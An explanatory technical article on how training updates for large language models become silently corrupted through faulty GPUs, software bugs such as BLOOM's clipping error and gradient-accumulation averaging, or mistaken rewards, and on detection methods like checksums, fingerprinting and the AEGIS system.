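# Corrupted gradient updates in large-model training, and the decision to stop a run

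## What is a training update, and when does it count as corrupted?

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes all of these numbers slightly, hundreds of thousands of times, so that the network predicts text better or succeeds at more tasks. Each of these changes is called an update. Thousands of chips work together to compute each update, and the whole run takes weeks or months. Every update starts from the parameters that the previous one produced.

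An update can be wrong because a chip miscalculates, a program contains a bug, a reward favours the wrong behaviour, or someone tampers with the run. Often no alarm goes off, and the engineers see at most an odd reading. They then have to decide whether to stop the run, return to an earlier state or carry on.

The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models describes a current run in detail in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models. The largest model has about 375 billion parameters. Its first and longest training stage took 450,000 steps and covered 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team's published settings give realistic values for most of the quantities in a training step.

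### From text to gradient

*PyTorch Distributed* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes a training step in PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, as a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer step.

In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text. For the 375-billion-parameter model, a batch is 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 33.6 million tokens. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how poorly the model predicted the batch. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the batch. The negative logarithm is 1.39 for a token the model gave a 25% probability and 0.11 for one it gave 90%.

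The backward pass works from the loss back through the layers to compute the gradient. The gradient has one entry per parameter, which measures how the loss changes when that parameter changes slightly. If a parameter's gradient is 0.01, raising the parameter by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.00001. The update therefore lowers that parameter to reduce the loss.

### Averaging across workers

Data parallelism splits each batch among many workers. A worker is a chip, or a group of chips, that computes a gradient on its own share of the data. With $N$ workers and equal shares, the gradient for the whole batch is the plain average

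$$\bar g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i ,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient from worker $i$. An operation called all-reduce takes an array of the same size from every worker, combines the arrays and returns the same result to each. The traffic is heavy. A model of one billion parameters needs an all-reduce over 4 gigabytes of gradients at every step, according to *The Big Send-off* (2025), a paper on such operations.

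In plain data parallelism, each worker holds a full copy of the model. All copies start with the same values because the software first sends one process's state to all the others. At every step, the workers receive the same averaged gradient and apply the same rule to it, so their parameters stay identical, as PyTorch's *Distributed Data Parallel* (2026) explains. This is also why engineers prefer to average gradients rather than parameters. If each worker took its own step and the workers then averaged their parameters, Li and colleagues point out, the running averages inside each worker's optimizer would diverge, and the result could differ a good deal from training on a single machine.

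If the averaged gradient is wrong, all copies of the model move to the same wrong values, so comparing the copies will not reveal the error.

The largest models differ from this picture in one way. At four bytes each, the parameters of the 375-billion-parameter model take up about 1.5 terabytes, and one of the chips that trained it has 141 gigabytes of memory. In *K2-Horizon* each chip therefore stores only a slice of the parameters, gradients and optimizer state, and the chips gather the parameters one layer at a time when they need them. All workers still compute with the same parameters, but only one copy is stored, split across the chips. If a chip updates its slice wrongly, there is no other copy of that slice to compare it with.

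### Clipping

Now and then the averaged gradient is very large. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, a 2012 paper, traced the danger to steep walls in the loss: a full-length step taken at such a wall can throw the parameters far from where they were. The remedy in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) was to shorten the gradient whenever its size passes a threshold. In current notation the rule is

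$$\tilde g = \begin{cases} \bar g & \text{if } \lVert \bar g\rVert \le c \\[4pt] \bar g\cdot\dfrac{c}{\lVert \bar g\rVert} & \text{if } \lVert \bar g\rVert > c \end{cases}$$

Here $\tilde g$ is the clipped gradient and $c$ is the threshold, which the K2 Team set to 1.0. The norm $\lVert \bar g\rVert$ is the overall size of the gradient, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm_* computes one norm over the gradients of all parameters, as if they formed a single list. By default, it raises no error when that norm is infinite or not a number.

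Clipping shortens the gradient without changing its direction. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls the technique almost standard for large language models and compares it to a fuse. Unlike a fuse, which breaks the circuit, clipping still lets training take the shortened step. This is harmless when the gradient is correct, because a shorter step in the right direction still lowers the loss on the current batch, but when the gradient is wrong, the step still goes in the wrong direction.

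### The optimizer step

The optimizer turns the clipped gradient into new parameters. Most large runs use AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced as a correction to an earlier method called Adam. It has become the default in many deep learning frameworks, according to the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026). Write $g_t$ for the clipped gradient at step $t$. AdamW then computes, separately for each parameter,

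$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2,$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t},$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha_t\lambda\,\theta_{t-1} - \alpha_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

- $\theta_t$ is the parameter after step $t$, and the update is the difference $\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}$.
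- $m_t$ is a running average of past gradients and $v_t$ a running average of their squares. Together they make up the optimizer state. Both start at zero.
- $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages forget. Loshchilov and Hutter give 0.9 and 0.999 as defaults; the K2 Team used 0.9 and 0.95.
- $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ correct for the start at zero. At the first step $m_1$ is only a tenth of the gradient, and dividing by $1-0.9$ restores it.
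- $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate, which scales the whole step. Its peak for the 375-billion-parameter model was 0.00014.
- $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, by default $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero.
- $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. The K2 Team's value of 0.073 shrinks each parameter by about one part in 100,000 per step at the peak learning rate.

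The formula follows PyTorch's *AdamW*, which multiplies the decay by the learning rate. The original paper multiplies it only by a separate schedule factor.

Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ scales each gradient relative to the recent size of that parameter's gradients. A parameter whose gradient has long been 0.01 therefore moves by about $\alpha_t$ per step, and so does one whose gradient has long been 10. Because the optimizer keeps running averages, a bad gradient remains in its state after the step that introduced it.

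### Checkpoints and rollbacks

A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything needed to resume training: the parameters, the optimizer state and the run's position in the data. The K2 Team wrote one about every 250 steps. They deleted older ones over time to save space, usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps.

The parameters alone are not enough to continue the same run, because the optimizer's averages would start again from zero. The K2 Team once discarded the optimizer state on purpose, when they changed the mixture of training text after 210,000 steps. They then brought the learning rate back up from near zero over the next 1,000 steps.

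A rollback returns a run to an earlier checkpoint and discards the steps taken since. *K2-Horizon* uses the word only when the team returned to a checkpoint older than the latest one, and calls a return to the latest one a restart.

Checkpoints exist mainly because machines fail. All-reduce needs every participant, so when one machine drops out, the others wait for data that never arrives. Eventually the wait times out, every process exits, and the job restarts from the last checkpoint, as Google describes in a developers' article on keeping a run alive through such failures. Google's checkpointing software, Orbax, writes a small marker file once all parts of a checkpoint have reached storage, and ignores any checkpoint without one. The marker shows that the checkpoint is complete, but not whether its numbers are right. A checkpoint saved after a wrong update contains that update's effects.

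A worker that returns a wrong number still joins the all-reduce on time with an array of the right size, so training continues without this disruption.

### What makes an update corrupted

An update is corrupted if it differs from the one that the intended computation would have produced from the intended data and reward. Ordinary rounding does not count. Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding the same gradients in a different order can change the last digits. Engineers accept this when they choose the number format.

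Suppose that 1,000 workers share a batch, and that the right gradient for one parameter is 0.01. For simplicity, let 999 workers report exactly that. One worker has a fault and reports 100. The average is

$$\frac{999\times 0.01 + 100}{1000} = 0.10999,$$

or about 0.11, eleven times the right value. All-reduce returns this number to all 1,000 workers, and every one of them applies it. Had the faulty worker reported −100, the average would have been about −0.09, with the wrong sign. A median in place of the average would have returned 0.01, which is the idea behind aggregation rules that resist bad workers.

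Clipping does not catch the error. If the rest of the gradient has a norm of 0.5, the wrong entry raises the total norm to 0.512, well under a threshold of 1.0. A bigger error does trigger clipping, but the wrong entry still dominates the gradient. If the faulty worker reports one million, the average for that parameter is about 1,000, so clipping divides the whole gradient by about 1,000 and shrinks the correct entries for all other parameters to about a thousandth of their size.

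Under AdamW, an elevenfold gradient can make the update smaller than it should be. Plain gradient descent would make the update eleven times too large, because its step is the learning rate times the gradient. AdamW also divides by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, which the bad value inflates. If the parameter's gradient has been 0.01 for a long time, then with the K2 Team's $\beta$ values the bad gradient raises $\hat m_t$ to 0.020 and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ to 0.026, and the parameter moves about three quarters as far as it should. The update is still corrupted, but nobody would suspect it from its size.

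A run of 450,000 steps with 1,000 workers would involve 450 million separate worker gradients. Such an error could occur in any of them, and the plain average gives each one equal weight.

The error in the example could have come from the hardware. A chip can multiply or add wrongly because a component has aged, had a manufacturing defect or, more rarely, was disturbed by radiation. When hardware gives a wrong result without signalling an error, engineers call this silent data corruption, or SDC. Memory chips carry error-correcting codes, extra bits that reveal many faults in stored data. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) explain in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that these codes do not cover mistakes made during a calculation.

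A software bug can also corrupt an update, even when the hardware works perfectly. PyTorch, for instance, groups gradients into buckets and averages one bucket at a time, and all workers must process the buckets in the same order. According to PyTorch's documentation, if the order differs, the result can be wrong or the backward pass can hang. A wrong result is harder to notice than a hang, because every chip adds correctly but the sums combine gradients from different buckets.

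Mistaken rewards arise in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from scores. In *K2-Horizon*, the model interacts with an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a verifier scores the outcome, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the verifier marks a failed attempt as a success, the update will make the failed behaviour more likely, even if the hardware and training code work correctly. Recomputing the step gives the same answer because the arithmetic was correct.

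Deliberate tampering can work through any of the other sources of corruption. An attacker might alter a gradient before averaging, change a line of code or manipulate a reward. A poisoned update is one that someone corrupted on purpose. Security researchers usually plan for the worst case, a Byzantine worker, which may send any values, whether by fault or intent.

An update can be unusual without being corrupted. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the open language model OLMo 2, describes sudden jumps in the gradient norm in batches that contained the same short string of tokens repeated many times, though a sequence that set off a jump in one ordering of the data might not do so after a reshuffle. If the developers meant to train on that text and the workers computed its gradient correctly, the update is correct, however large it is. It may still harm the model, and a team may still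 want to skip it. The OLMo 2 developers later removed documents with 32 or more such repetitions and added a check that leaves any remaining ones out of the loss. If a bug had then switched that check off, the same text could have produced the same gradient, but the update would have been corrupted because the developers no longer meant to train on that text.

So the size of a reading is not enough to tell whether an update is corrupted. An anomaly, meaning any reading outside its usual range, can come from a correct update on odd text, a learning rate that is too high, or a faulty chip. And a corrupted update may produce no anomaly. For example, the worker that reported 100 instead of 0.01 changed the gradient norm by just over 2%.

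## How do faulty chips put wrong numbers into gradients without an alarm?

Hardware with error-correcting memory computes check bits when it writes data and again when it reads the data back. If a bit has flipped in between, the two sets of check bits differ, and the hardware can usually repair the flip or at least report it.

Check bits in memory do not catch a wrong multiplication. Suppose a chip multiplies 6 by 7 and gets 46. It stores 46 with check bits for 46, so every later read confirms only that the stored number has not changed. Checks on the arithmetic itself are rare. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), a paper on the processors in Facebook's data centres, describes the error correction inside their functional blocks as minimal. A miscalculation can also be hard to find afterwards. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a one-off arithmetic error, unlike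 a broken storage cell, leaves no lasting fault to inspect.

A faulty chip can corrupt the gradient in two ways. It may miscalculate the gradient itself during the backward pass. Or it may miscalculate an intermediate result during the forward pass; later layers then use that result, and the backward pass computes gradients from it. Either way, all-reduce averages the wrong gradient with the right ones.

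### Why a defective unit can pass its tests

Engineers often model a defect as a stuck-at fault, a wire inside the chip that always carries a 1 or always carries a 0. In binary, 42 is 101010. If the wire for the bit worth 4 always carries a 1, a chip that should return 42 returns 101110, which is 46. The same chip multiplies 6 by 9 correctly, because 54 is 110110 and already has a 1 in that place, so a test that uses only 6 × 9 misses the fault.

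Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated such faults in the circuit design of a data-centre GPU, a type of graphics processor that many companies use for training. They ran 63 small test programs on the simulated chip, which took more than three million hours of simulator time. About 28,000 combinations of fault and program ended in a reported error or a hang, and about 25,000 ended in wrong output with no error reported. The fault was therefore silent in nearly half of the cases where it had any effect.

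Most of the wrong output also looked harmless. Training software often checks for infinities and for NaN ("not a number", the code a chip returns for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero). Only 1.01% of the roughly 600 million wrong numbers in the simulation were of either kind. Half were zeros, and the rest were ordinary numbers with some bits changed. The check works better than this percentage suggests, since a single NaN among many wrong numbers can set it off, but it catches nothing if none of the wrong numbers is an infinity or a NaN.

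Real defects are less consistent than a stuck wire. In a July 2025 engineering article, Meta listed voltage, clock frequency, temperature and age among the conditions that affect whether a fault appears, and described devices that fail a test only after months of use. Because the fault also depends on the data, a complete test would have to try every possible combination of values, which is impractical.

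A faulty GPU may give wrong results only occasionally. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model 50 times with identical settings on one GPU at ByteDance, and the loss diverged in only one run. They traced the fault to one matrix multiplication and repeated it 920,000 times with the same inputs. The correct value was about −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. They estimated the error rate at about two in a billion. This rate must count single calculations inside the matrix multiplication, because even one error in 920,000 repetitions would be more than one in a million.

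The fault also depended on the size of the numbers. When Lei and colleagues scaled the two input matrices up or down, errors appeared in some ranges and never in others. Because the errors came and went, they fit better with a signal that only just arrives in time than with a stuck wire. A stuck wire would explain the dependence on inputs, but it would give the same wrong answer every time for the same inputs. Tung and colleagues cite research that found such marginal timing to be the main source of silent corruption in ordinary processors.

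### How often it happens

In *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, Google estimated that silent corruption would affect training "every week or two" in a run on a large fleet of its own chips spread over several data centres.

Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training on up to 16,000 GPUs, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). That is one every nine days, in line with Google's estimate. Tung and colleagues put the share at only 1.4% of the run's unexpected interruptions. But the count covers only corruption that stopped the run and that engineers then identified.

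Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the training software immediately repeated any step with suspicious readings. This happened for around 0.25% of steps, and 6% of the repeated steps turned out to have hardware corruption, which is about one confirmed corrupted step in 6,700. At that rate, a run of 450,000 steps, the length of the K2 Team's first training stage, would have about 68 corrupted steps. The true number could be higher, because Google repeated only steps that already looked suspicious.

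Meta estimates silent faults at about one per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random bit flips that engineers used to worry about most. Meta does not say over what period, but at that rate a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would contain about 16 defective ones. This changes the remedy, because a defective chip keeps producing errors until someone removes it, while a random flip, caused for instance by a cosmic ray, can hit any chip and is unlikely to hit the same one twice.

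### Training on machines known to be defective

Ma and colleagues, at Harvard and Amazon, measured how such chips affect a model. A cloud provider gave them access to 15 machines that had failed its tests because of silent corruption. Some had been healthy at first and began to fail only after use in training. The researchers paired each of the 15 with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both with the same settings. A compiler fixed the order of every operation, and all healthy machines produced identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the defect.

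Errors build on earlier errors, so it is hard to tell how much damage a chip does at any one moment. Ma and colleagues therefore measured the damage at three levels and corrected the defective machine at different points.

**Single blocks of the model.** This test compared a defective machine with a healthy one after each attention block and each feed-forward block, the two main components of a language model's layers, and then overwrote the defective machine's result with the correct one. Twelve of the 15 defective machines made errors. The worst got 2.9% of the numbers in its attention results wrong during the forward pass, while the mildest made about one error in 135 trillion numbers. Errors came in bursts separated by long correct stretches. On one machine, the wrong numbers in the backward pass were off by a factor of trillions on average in the worst case.

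Researchers let errors build up on defective machines through one training step, compared each machine's gradient with the correct one, and then reset its parameters to the correct values. The norm of the difference was at most 5.1% of the correct gradient's norm, and on 12 machines it stayed below 2%. Each defective machine computed the entire gradient in this test. In a run with 1,000 equal workers, averaging would shrink a 5.1% error from one of them to about 0.005%. But if a single value were off by a factor of trillions, averaging would still leave a huge error.

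In the final test, errors accumulated over 2,500 training steps without correction. The loss on all 15 defective machines stayed almost identical to the loss on the healthy ones, but their parameters kept drifting further from those of the healthy machines. One machine matched its healthy partner exactly for 450 steps, then made its first errors and began to drift quickly.

Machines with frequent errors and machines with rare ones drifted at similar rates. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors mainly start the drift and that training then increases it, because a small difference in parameters leads to different gradients at the next step.

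Parameters that differ from those a healthy machine would produce are not necessarily worse. Ma and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning (further training) a finished seven-billion-parameter model on six sets of questions, using defective and healthy machines. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it on a healthy machine with the training examples in a different order. On most defective machines, the models scored about as well as on healthy ones. On one question set, CosmosQA, changing the order changed 6.7% of the answers, while all but one of the defective machines changed at most 6.2%. The exception is described below.

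The paper describes the faults' effect as comparable to reordering the data. This holds for most of the results, but on a set of science questions, six of the 15 machines changed more answers than reordering did. The largest change was 21.5%, compared with 14.6% for reordering.

The exception was a machine whose loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning on CosmosQA. The resulting model answered no test questions correctly. On the same machine, the model for a reading-comprehension set also scored zero, while the models for the other four sets scored normally. Some other machines had loss spikes halfway through fine-tuning, but training had time to recover. Many combinations of machine and task had no spikes.

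These results may understate the danger for a large run. Ma and colleagues saw no loss spikes when training from scratch, but they trained for only 2,500 steps, less than 1% of a 450,000-step run. Frequent checks also seem to suppress the errors. One machine rarely made errors when the researchers paused to compare every block, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they compared less often. They suspect that the pauses reduced the load on the chips, and that these chips fail mostly under heavy load.

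### Checking a multiplication with a sum

Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, and there is a cheap way to check it. Take two matrices $A$ and $B$, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by $\mathbf 1$ adds up each of its rows. Because the order of grouping does not matter in a chain of multiplications,

$$(AB)\mathbf 1 = A(B\mathbf 1).$$

The left side multiplies the matrices first and then adds up the rows of the result. The right side adds up the rows of $B$ first, and then needs only a small multiplication. For example,

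$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of $AB$ add up to 41 and 93. On the other side, the rows of $B$ add up to 11 and 15, and

$$A\begin{pmatrix}11\\15\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\times 11+2\times 15\\3\times 11+4\times 15\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}41\\93\end{pmatrix}.$$

If a faulty chip had returned 54 instead of 50, the second row of the product would have added up to 97 instead of 93. This mismatch reveals the error and the row it is in. Two errors in the same row can cancel each other out, but this is unlikely. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check needs 4,096 times fewer multiplications than the product itself.

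In exact arithmetic, any mismatch would prove an error. But training uses rounded numbers, most often in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 512 and 1,024, it can store only multiples of 4. If a row of the correct product contains 601 and 701, the chip stores 600 and 700, so the row adds up to 1,300 instead of 1,302 even though the chip is working correctly. In a row of 4,096 numbers of this size, random rounding errors typically add up to about 70, so a fault that changes one number by 4 is too small to distinguish from rounding error.

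The engineer therefore has to choose how large a mismatch to tolerate. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between missed faults and false alarms. Its method avoids the trade-off by using whole-number arithmetic, which involves no rounding, but training mostly uses arithmetic that rounds its results.

Ma and colleagues tested checksums on their 15 defective machines. They used float32, a 32-bit format with much finer rounding than bfloat16, and the checksums regularly flagged errors on only one machine. When they repeated the check in bfloat16, it raised alarms on healthy machines. The usual formula for the tolerance assumes that the row length times the relative rounding error is at most 0.01, but for 4,096 numbers in bfloat16 this product is 32. Ma and colleagues concluded that recomputing results may be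 the best way to detect such faults reliably.

### Catching faults during a live run

Lei and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, built AEGIS, a detection system that avoids the rounding problem. Modern GPUs multiply bfloat16 numbers but add up the products in float32, and round to bfloat16 only at the end. AEGIS computes its checksum from the float32 values before this rounding. In a test with artificial errors, these checksums caught nearly all errors of a size that checksums of the rounded values almost always missed. Checksums of the rounded values did as well only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger.

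AEGIS works in two stages. The first runs alongside training and uses checksums and fingerprints to look for signs of trouble. The second compares the fingerprints and exactly repeats any calculation whose checksum looked wrong. AEGIS reports a fault only if the second stage confirms it.

Besides the matrix checksum, AEGIS uses a similar one for attention, which combines information from different positions in the text. At each position, attention takes a weighted average whose weights add up to 1. The backward pass distributes the gradient with the same weights, so the total going in must equal the total coming out. Comparing the two totals therefore checks several multiplications, including some of the forward-pass multiplications that produced the weights.

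Fingerprinting compares results that training already computes twice. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results after the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. On a healthy chip with deterministic software, both results have the same bits. AEGIS condenses each result into a short code with XOR, which records whether the number of ones in each bit position is odd or even. A single flipped bit changes the code, but two flips in the same position cancel out, so Xia and colleagues add a second code that also depends on where each number sits in the result.

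Comparing fingerprints requires no tolerance, because any difference counts. However, a fault that produces the same wrong result both times leaves identical fingerprints, so the comparison misses it. Lei and colleagues report that all the faults they observed were intermittent, but this may partly be because fingerprints can only reveal faults that come and go. The tests that ByteDance's GPUs must pass before they join a training run would also have caught steadier faults more easily.

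When a checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS saves the row with the largest mismatch and the inputs needed to recompute it. It waits until the GPU is idle, which happens regularly in large runs because different GPUs hold different layers of the model and each must wait for data from its neighbours. It then recomputes the row and compares the bits. AEGIS checks any remaining rows in a short slot at the end of each training step. If the fault is real, it reports the GPU so the run can restart from a checkpoint without it.

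To limit recomputations, AEGIS doubles its tolerance after a suspicious mismatch and lowers it again after a quiet period. It also checks only a sample of the multiplications. Checking every multiplication slowed training by about 2.4% in tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, while sampling slowed it by 0.86% in production. Over the whole deployment of 35 million GPU-hours, that would amount to about 300,000 GPU-hours, or 30 hours on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs.

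AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Three caused visible training failures, such as an unexpected NaN in the loss, and the other 15 gave no outward sign. At 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days, which is close to the rates from Google and Meta. The comparison is rough because Meta counted interruptions, and most of the incidents AEGIS found at ByteDance did not interrupt training.

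Thirteen of the incidents came in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to removing faulty GPUs. Every fault they detected was reproducible on the same GPU, though it took anywhere from seconds to days to recur. One GPU with a memory fault passed all offline tests after a reboot, but the same fault returned a month later.

Fingerprints detected 12 of the 18 incidents, while checksums and a related warning system detected six. The difference is partly because AEGIS applied checksums only to a small sample. Fingerprints also cover operations other than matrix multiplication, such as the normalisation steps that keep numbers within a manageable range. The results give some support to Ma and colleagues' view that recomputation is more reliable, and to their suspicion that many errors arise outside matrix multiplication.

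Two of the faults show how differently GPUs can fail. One GPU returned a matrix with errors in a regular grid, mostly four wrong numbers in a row. Lei and colleagues traced all the errors to one of the chip's many execution units, whose matrix circuits gave wrong results while its other circuits handled the same inputs correctly. On another GPU, one bit of a number changed after the forward pass saved it and before the backward pass read it. Error-correcting memory should prevent this, but it reported nothing, possibly because the correction mechanism was itself defective.

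They saw no corruption in transfers between GPUs. Their explanation is that several layers of checks protect these transfers, while the arithmetic has few.

### Misses and false warnings

Lei and colleagues also compared AEGIS with the GPU vendor's diagnostic tests on eight machines that had already produced silent corruption. AEGIS ran during ten training jobs on each machine and found the fault on all eight, though no single check in AEGIS caught them all. The vendor's tests, which take hours, found the fault on two. Other researchers had reported that such tests catch about 70% of faulty GPUs, but these eight machines had passed strict tests before they entered service, so the faults that were easy to find had already been screened out.

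The score of eight out of eight is little evidence about undiscovered faults, because the comparison could include only machines already known to be faulty. To look for such faults, Lei and colleagues periodically ran identical training jobs and compared the losses, and they examined unexpected crashes and NaNs. They found one more faulty GPU, whose errors had occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS does not cover. They acknowledge that they may have missed other faults. Matching losses are also weak evidence that machines are healthy, because the models on defective machines at Harvard and Amazon drifted apart with almost no difference in loss.

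False warnings came mainly from a supplementary check. At the end of each step, AEGIS compares the workers' checksum mismatches and issues a warning if one is far larger than the rest, for example a million times the 90th percentile. Of the 21 warnings from this check, 11 came from GPUs with faults that the researchers could reproduce. Six came from a single GPU over a month, and offline tests never confirmed a fault in it. Three came from different GPUs during the first phase of training, when unusual values are common. The published breakdown does not account for the remaining warning.

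Even a confirmed mismatch does not always mean a faulty chip. In one case the GPU was working correctly, but the training software read invalid input data and a program then wrote its results to the wrong place in memory. The recomputed result no longer matched the original, so AEGIS raised the same alarm as for a hardware fault.

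## How do software errors and mistaken rewards produce wrong updates that look normal?

Recomputing a step can expose a faulty chip but not a software bug, because every working chip runs the same faulty program. If training is deterministic, recomputing the step gives the same wrong numbers, bit for bit.

The loss is not much help either. One update changes it by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_j g_j\,\Delta\theta_j ,$$

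where $g_j$ is the gradient for parameter $j$ and $\Delta\theta_j$ is the change to that parameter. When the parameters move against their gradients, the terms are negative and the loss falls. If a bug stops nine parameters in ten from moving, their terms become zero, but the remaining terms are still negative. The loss falls more slowly than it should, and the engineers have no correct run to show them how fast it ought to fall.

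Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, report a bug of this kind from Amazon, where they tested three training frameworks on newly released models. The software stored the weights in bfloat16 and updated them with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.000005. The loss looked normal, but 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old value because of rounding. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight that moves by 0.000005 rounds back to its old value, and the same happens at the next step. Only for weights smaller than about 0.002 are neighbouring numbers close enough for a step of that size to change the stored value.

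Other bugs change the loss itself, so the curve measures the wrong thing. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the software left the token that ends a reply out of the loss, so the model was not trained to stop. The loss on the rest of each reply fell as usual. For gpt-oss-20b, the loading code swapped the rows and columns of one matrix in each of 32 sub-networks. The matrices were square, so checking their shape could not catch the swap. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, while guessing at random among 200,000 tokens would give 12.2. The loss still fell, and the run passed the team's checks for stable training.

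Wen and colleagues found 61 problems in all. In 32 of them, training went on with no error message and a falling loss.

### Where the bugs are

In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 88 silent training errors with known causes, mostly from closed GitHub bug reports. The user's own training code caused 32% and the training framework another 32%. Mathematical operations and hardware caused 12% each, the compiler 8%, and other factors 4%. The researchers chose well-documented cases that they could probably reproduce, so intermittent faults, including many hardware faults, are likely to be under-represented.

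The worst case in the collection is from BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. It trained on 384 GPUs from March to July 2022 and used about a million compute hours, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*.

BLOOM was too large for one GPU, so the software split individual layers across several GPUs, a method called tensor parallelism. Each GPU held a slice of the large matrices. The normalisation layers were too small to be worth splitting, so each GPU kept a full copy. These copies have to stay identical.

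The optimizer, from the open-source training library DeepSpeed, had a bug in gradient clipping. For layers not split across GPUs, it clipped the gradient only on the first GPU. If the gradient norm was 4 and the limit was 1, the first GPU scaled the gradient to a quarter of its size and the others left it unchanged. An optimizer like AdamW would cancel out a constant factor, but the clipping factor changes from step to step, so the running averages on the first GPU diverged from those on the others, and the copies of these layers drifted apart.

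The loss and accuracy looked normal, probably because each GPU kept training its slices of the model together with its own copy of the normalisation layers, so the two continued to fit each other. The damage appears when someone merges the slices into one file, which holds only one copy of each normalisation layer. Teams do this when training ends or when they have to change how they divide the model among GPUs.

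The BLOOM developers found the problem after 10 days, while investigating a different error. Jiang and colleagues say in one place that diagnosis and repair took 12 days, and in another that it took 9 days to merge the weights and limit the damage. When they reproduced the bug in a small model, merging its copies of the weights raised validation loss by 1.1% after 2,000 steps and by 3.1% after 4,000. A list of changes to DeepSpeed includes the line "Also clip all tp rank parameters", which matches this bug, though the list does not mention BLOOM.

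Unlike an error in the averaged gradient, this mistake would have shown up in a comparison of the copies as soon as clipping first took effect.

### An average of averages

A bug in a widely used library can affect many teams at once. In October 2024, Unsloth, which develops software for fine-tuning language models, showed that most training frameworks computed the wrong average when they split a batch into parts (muellerzr, 2024, *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*).

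Splitting a batch into smaller groups saves memory. In an example from Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, a GPU that has room for only 8 sequences can reach a batch size of 32 by processing four groups of 8, adding up the gradients, and updating the parameters once. The result should match that of processing all 32 sequences together.

The loss is an average over tokens, and the software took that average within each group and then averaged the groups. This gives the right answer only if all groups contain the same number of tokens. Take one parameter and two groups. The first has 10 tokens, each with a gradient of 1.0, and the second has 90 tokens, each with a gradient of −0.2. The correct average is

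$$\frac{10\times 1.0 + 90\times(-0.2)}{100} = -0.08,$$

while the average of the two averages is

$$\frac{1.0 + (-0.2)}{2} = 0.4 .$$

The wrong gradient is five times too large and has the wrong sign, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction. Each token in the short group counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. A model trained this way learns too much from short replies, but its loss curve looks normal.

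Comparing runs with and without splitting revealed the error, because their losses should have matched. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) credits the first report to a user, bnjmn_marie, and confirms that the losses differed. Unsloth traced the error by removing the division. The loss curves then matched, which left the denominator as the only likely cause. The fix is to count the tokens in all groups first and divide by the total.

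Pretraining on sequences of equal length, such as the K2 Team's 8,192 tokens, largely avoids the problem, but fine-tuning on conversations does not because replies differ in length. Averaging across workers causes the same problem when some workers have more tokens that count towards the loss than others.

DeepSpeed had further bugs in the same part of the step. According to a DeepSpeed bug report, one bug in the optimizer that BLOOM had used left the last group's gradient out of the average across workers. DeepSpeed's *Fix bf16 gradient norm divergence with ZeRO stage 0* describes code that divided all gradients by 65,536 to undo a scaling that had never been applied. AdamW makes such a mistake hard to see because the factor cancels out except for the effect of the small constant $\epsilon$. A parameter with a steady gradient of 0.01 would still take steps of 94% of the right size, so some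 of the model would train almost normally. A parameter with a gradient of 0.00001 would take steps of only 1.5% of the right size, because its scaled gradient is far smaller than $\epsilon$.

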